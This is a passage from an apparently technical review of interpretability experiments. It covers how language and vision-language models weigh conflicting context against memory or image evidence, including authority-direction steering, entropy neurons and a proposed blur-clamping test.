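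In their main intervention, they replaced the hidden activity at one layer with activity from a picture of a normal banana. Across the nine models tested, this changed between 60% and 84% of answers from the colour shown to the usual colour. The replacement removes the evidence for the colour shown, so it changes the cue itself and doesn't test what sets the cue's weight. For steering, they added the average difference in activity between altered and normal pictures. This improved accuracy by at most 3.4 percentage points, a net gain of 10 correct answers out of 293. A second method, which adjusted only selected features that differed between the two kinds of picture, gained at most 3.8 points. Both methods target whether an object has an unusual colour. Picture quality never varied, so there is no reason to think that either method changes a reliability signal.

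A third candidate is a group of "entropy neurons", which change how spread out a language model's output probabilities are but have little effect on their order. Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, fixed 12 of these neurons at their average values in Phi-1.5. The prompts contained false statements, such as that Paris is the capital of Italy. Among answers that had matched neither the statement nor the model's memory, 2.5% switched to the statement, compared with 0.3% when they fixed random neurons instead. Among answers that had followed memory, 0.4% switched to the statement, compared with 0.2% for random neurons.

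Neurons that mainly adjust overall confidence should have small effects, because making all the probabilities more or less extreme does not change the top answer. All the false statements were also equally plain, so the experiment could not show whether the neurons respond to reliability.

### Swapping the authority of a statement

In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) varied something close to reliability. They told models either that the grass was "definitely purple" or that there was an unverified rumour that it was purple, then asked for its colour. Across many such questions, Qwen2.5-7B followed the confident statement 90% of the time and the rumour 14% of the time.

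They found a direction for authority using only prompts in which the statement agreed with the model's memory, for example that the grass was green, so the direction could not simply reflect a decision to override memory. They then took matched pairs of prompts with false statements, one with high authority and one with low, and swapped the activity along this direction at eight layers. By their measure, this closed 68% of the gap between the two kinds of prompt in Qwen, 56% in Llama-3.1-8B and 30% in OLMo-2-7B. Swapping activity along random directions had almost no effect.

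These percentages are easy to misread because a complete exchange would score 200%. In a version of the experiment about what objects are made of, the average probability of the false answer was 0.60 with high authority and 0.03 with low authority. After an intervention that gave each prompt the opposite level of authority, the probabilities were 0.35 and 0.17. Shih and colleagues add the two changes, 0.25 and 0.14, and divide the sum by the original gap of 0.57, which gives about 68%. If the direction carried the whole effect of authority, the two probabilities would have swapped, and each change would have equaled the full gap. A score of 68% therefore means that the prompts moved about a third of the way on average, and clamping the direction at a single value would probably leave about two-thirds of the gap.

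The evidence that the direction is specific to authority is strongest in Qwen, where its effect was 18 times that of the best control built from ordinary differences in activity. In the other two models, its effect was two to three times that of the best such control, and a second type of control did nearly as well as the authority direction. Adding more directions increased the effect in Qwen, but directions computed from shuffled authority labels usually worked at least as well.

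The signal may also be fairly specific to the type of question. On questions about materials, a direction learned from other material questions closed 57% of the gap, while one learned from colour questions closed only 9%. In another pair of tasks, a probe could decode authority almost perfectly, but changing the authority signal at any single layer had almost no effect on which source the model followed.

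Steering along the authority direction favoured whatever colour the statement named, as a signal attached to a source should. But authoritative wording is only a rough substitute for reliability. Nobody can calculate how much weight an unverified rumour deserves, and since everyone knows what colour grass is, an ideal observer would probably answer "green" in both cases. The experiment also used only two levels of authority and did not vary the reliability of the model's memory. It could have used more levels, since *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) finds that compliance with the same wrong answer rises gradually as the wording of its source becomes more authoritative.

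### A test that joins the two lines

Vision-language models already give noisy images less weight in some tasks, as Ma and colleagues found, so a causal test would have an effect to explain. Xie and Alanwar's task, in which a model locates a marker on a ruled line, could be adapted for this purpose:

1. Blur the image to several levels and measure the variance of the model's errors with the image alone. For the text, use a written reading with random error of known size, and state that size in the prompt.
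2. Using only trials with the image alone, find a direction in the hidden activity that tracks the image's variance but not the marker's position.
3. Show both sources with a small conflict, in both directions, and measure the image's weight at every level of blur.
4. Clamp the signal at one value for all levels of blur, and measure the weights again.

The table gives the predicted weight on the image when the text has a variance of 4 (in arbitrary units). The fixed preference in the table divides the ratio of the image's influence to the text's by four.

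| Intervention | Image variance 1 | Image variance 4 | Image variance 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Clamp the image signal at 4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Swap the signal between the clearest and noisiest images | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Add a fixed preference for text | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.06 |
| Change only confidence in the final answer | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

As with the tapes, clamping the image signal should leave the weight sensitive to the text's variance and should not change estimates made from the image alone.

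The clamp would probably have to cover the positions that represent the image. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues found that replacing activity only at the last position changed almost none of the models' answers from the colour shown to the usual colour. The experimenter should also record the probability of every possible answer, because Xie and Alanwar's models often copied a number from the text. If a model switches between its sources instead of blending them, the clamp should hold constant how often it chooses each one.

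If no clamp flattened the curve, the model might have no separate reliability signal. A blurred image could just supply weaker evidence, as in the additive rule that Barua and colleagues fitted.

A search of arXiv found no experiment that combines all these steps. Shih and colleagues come closest, having found their signal without using conflicts and then altered it during conflicts. An experimenter could extend their design by replacing the confident or doubtful wording with track records, for which the ideal weights are known. Suppose one source is right 90% of the time and another 75%, their errors are independent, and they disagree about a question with two equally likely answers. The odds favour the first source by 9 to 3, so an ideal observer would give its answer a probability of 0.75. If the experimenter clamped the first source's signal at the value for a source that is right 60%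 of the time, the odds would become 1.5 to 3 and the probability should fall to 0.33. The experiment would require an open-weight model that takes track records into account, and some of the models that Zhang, Jiang and Lu tested did not.
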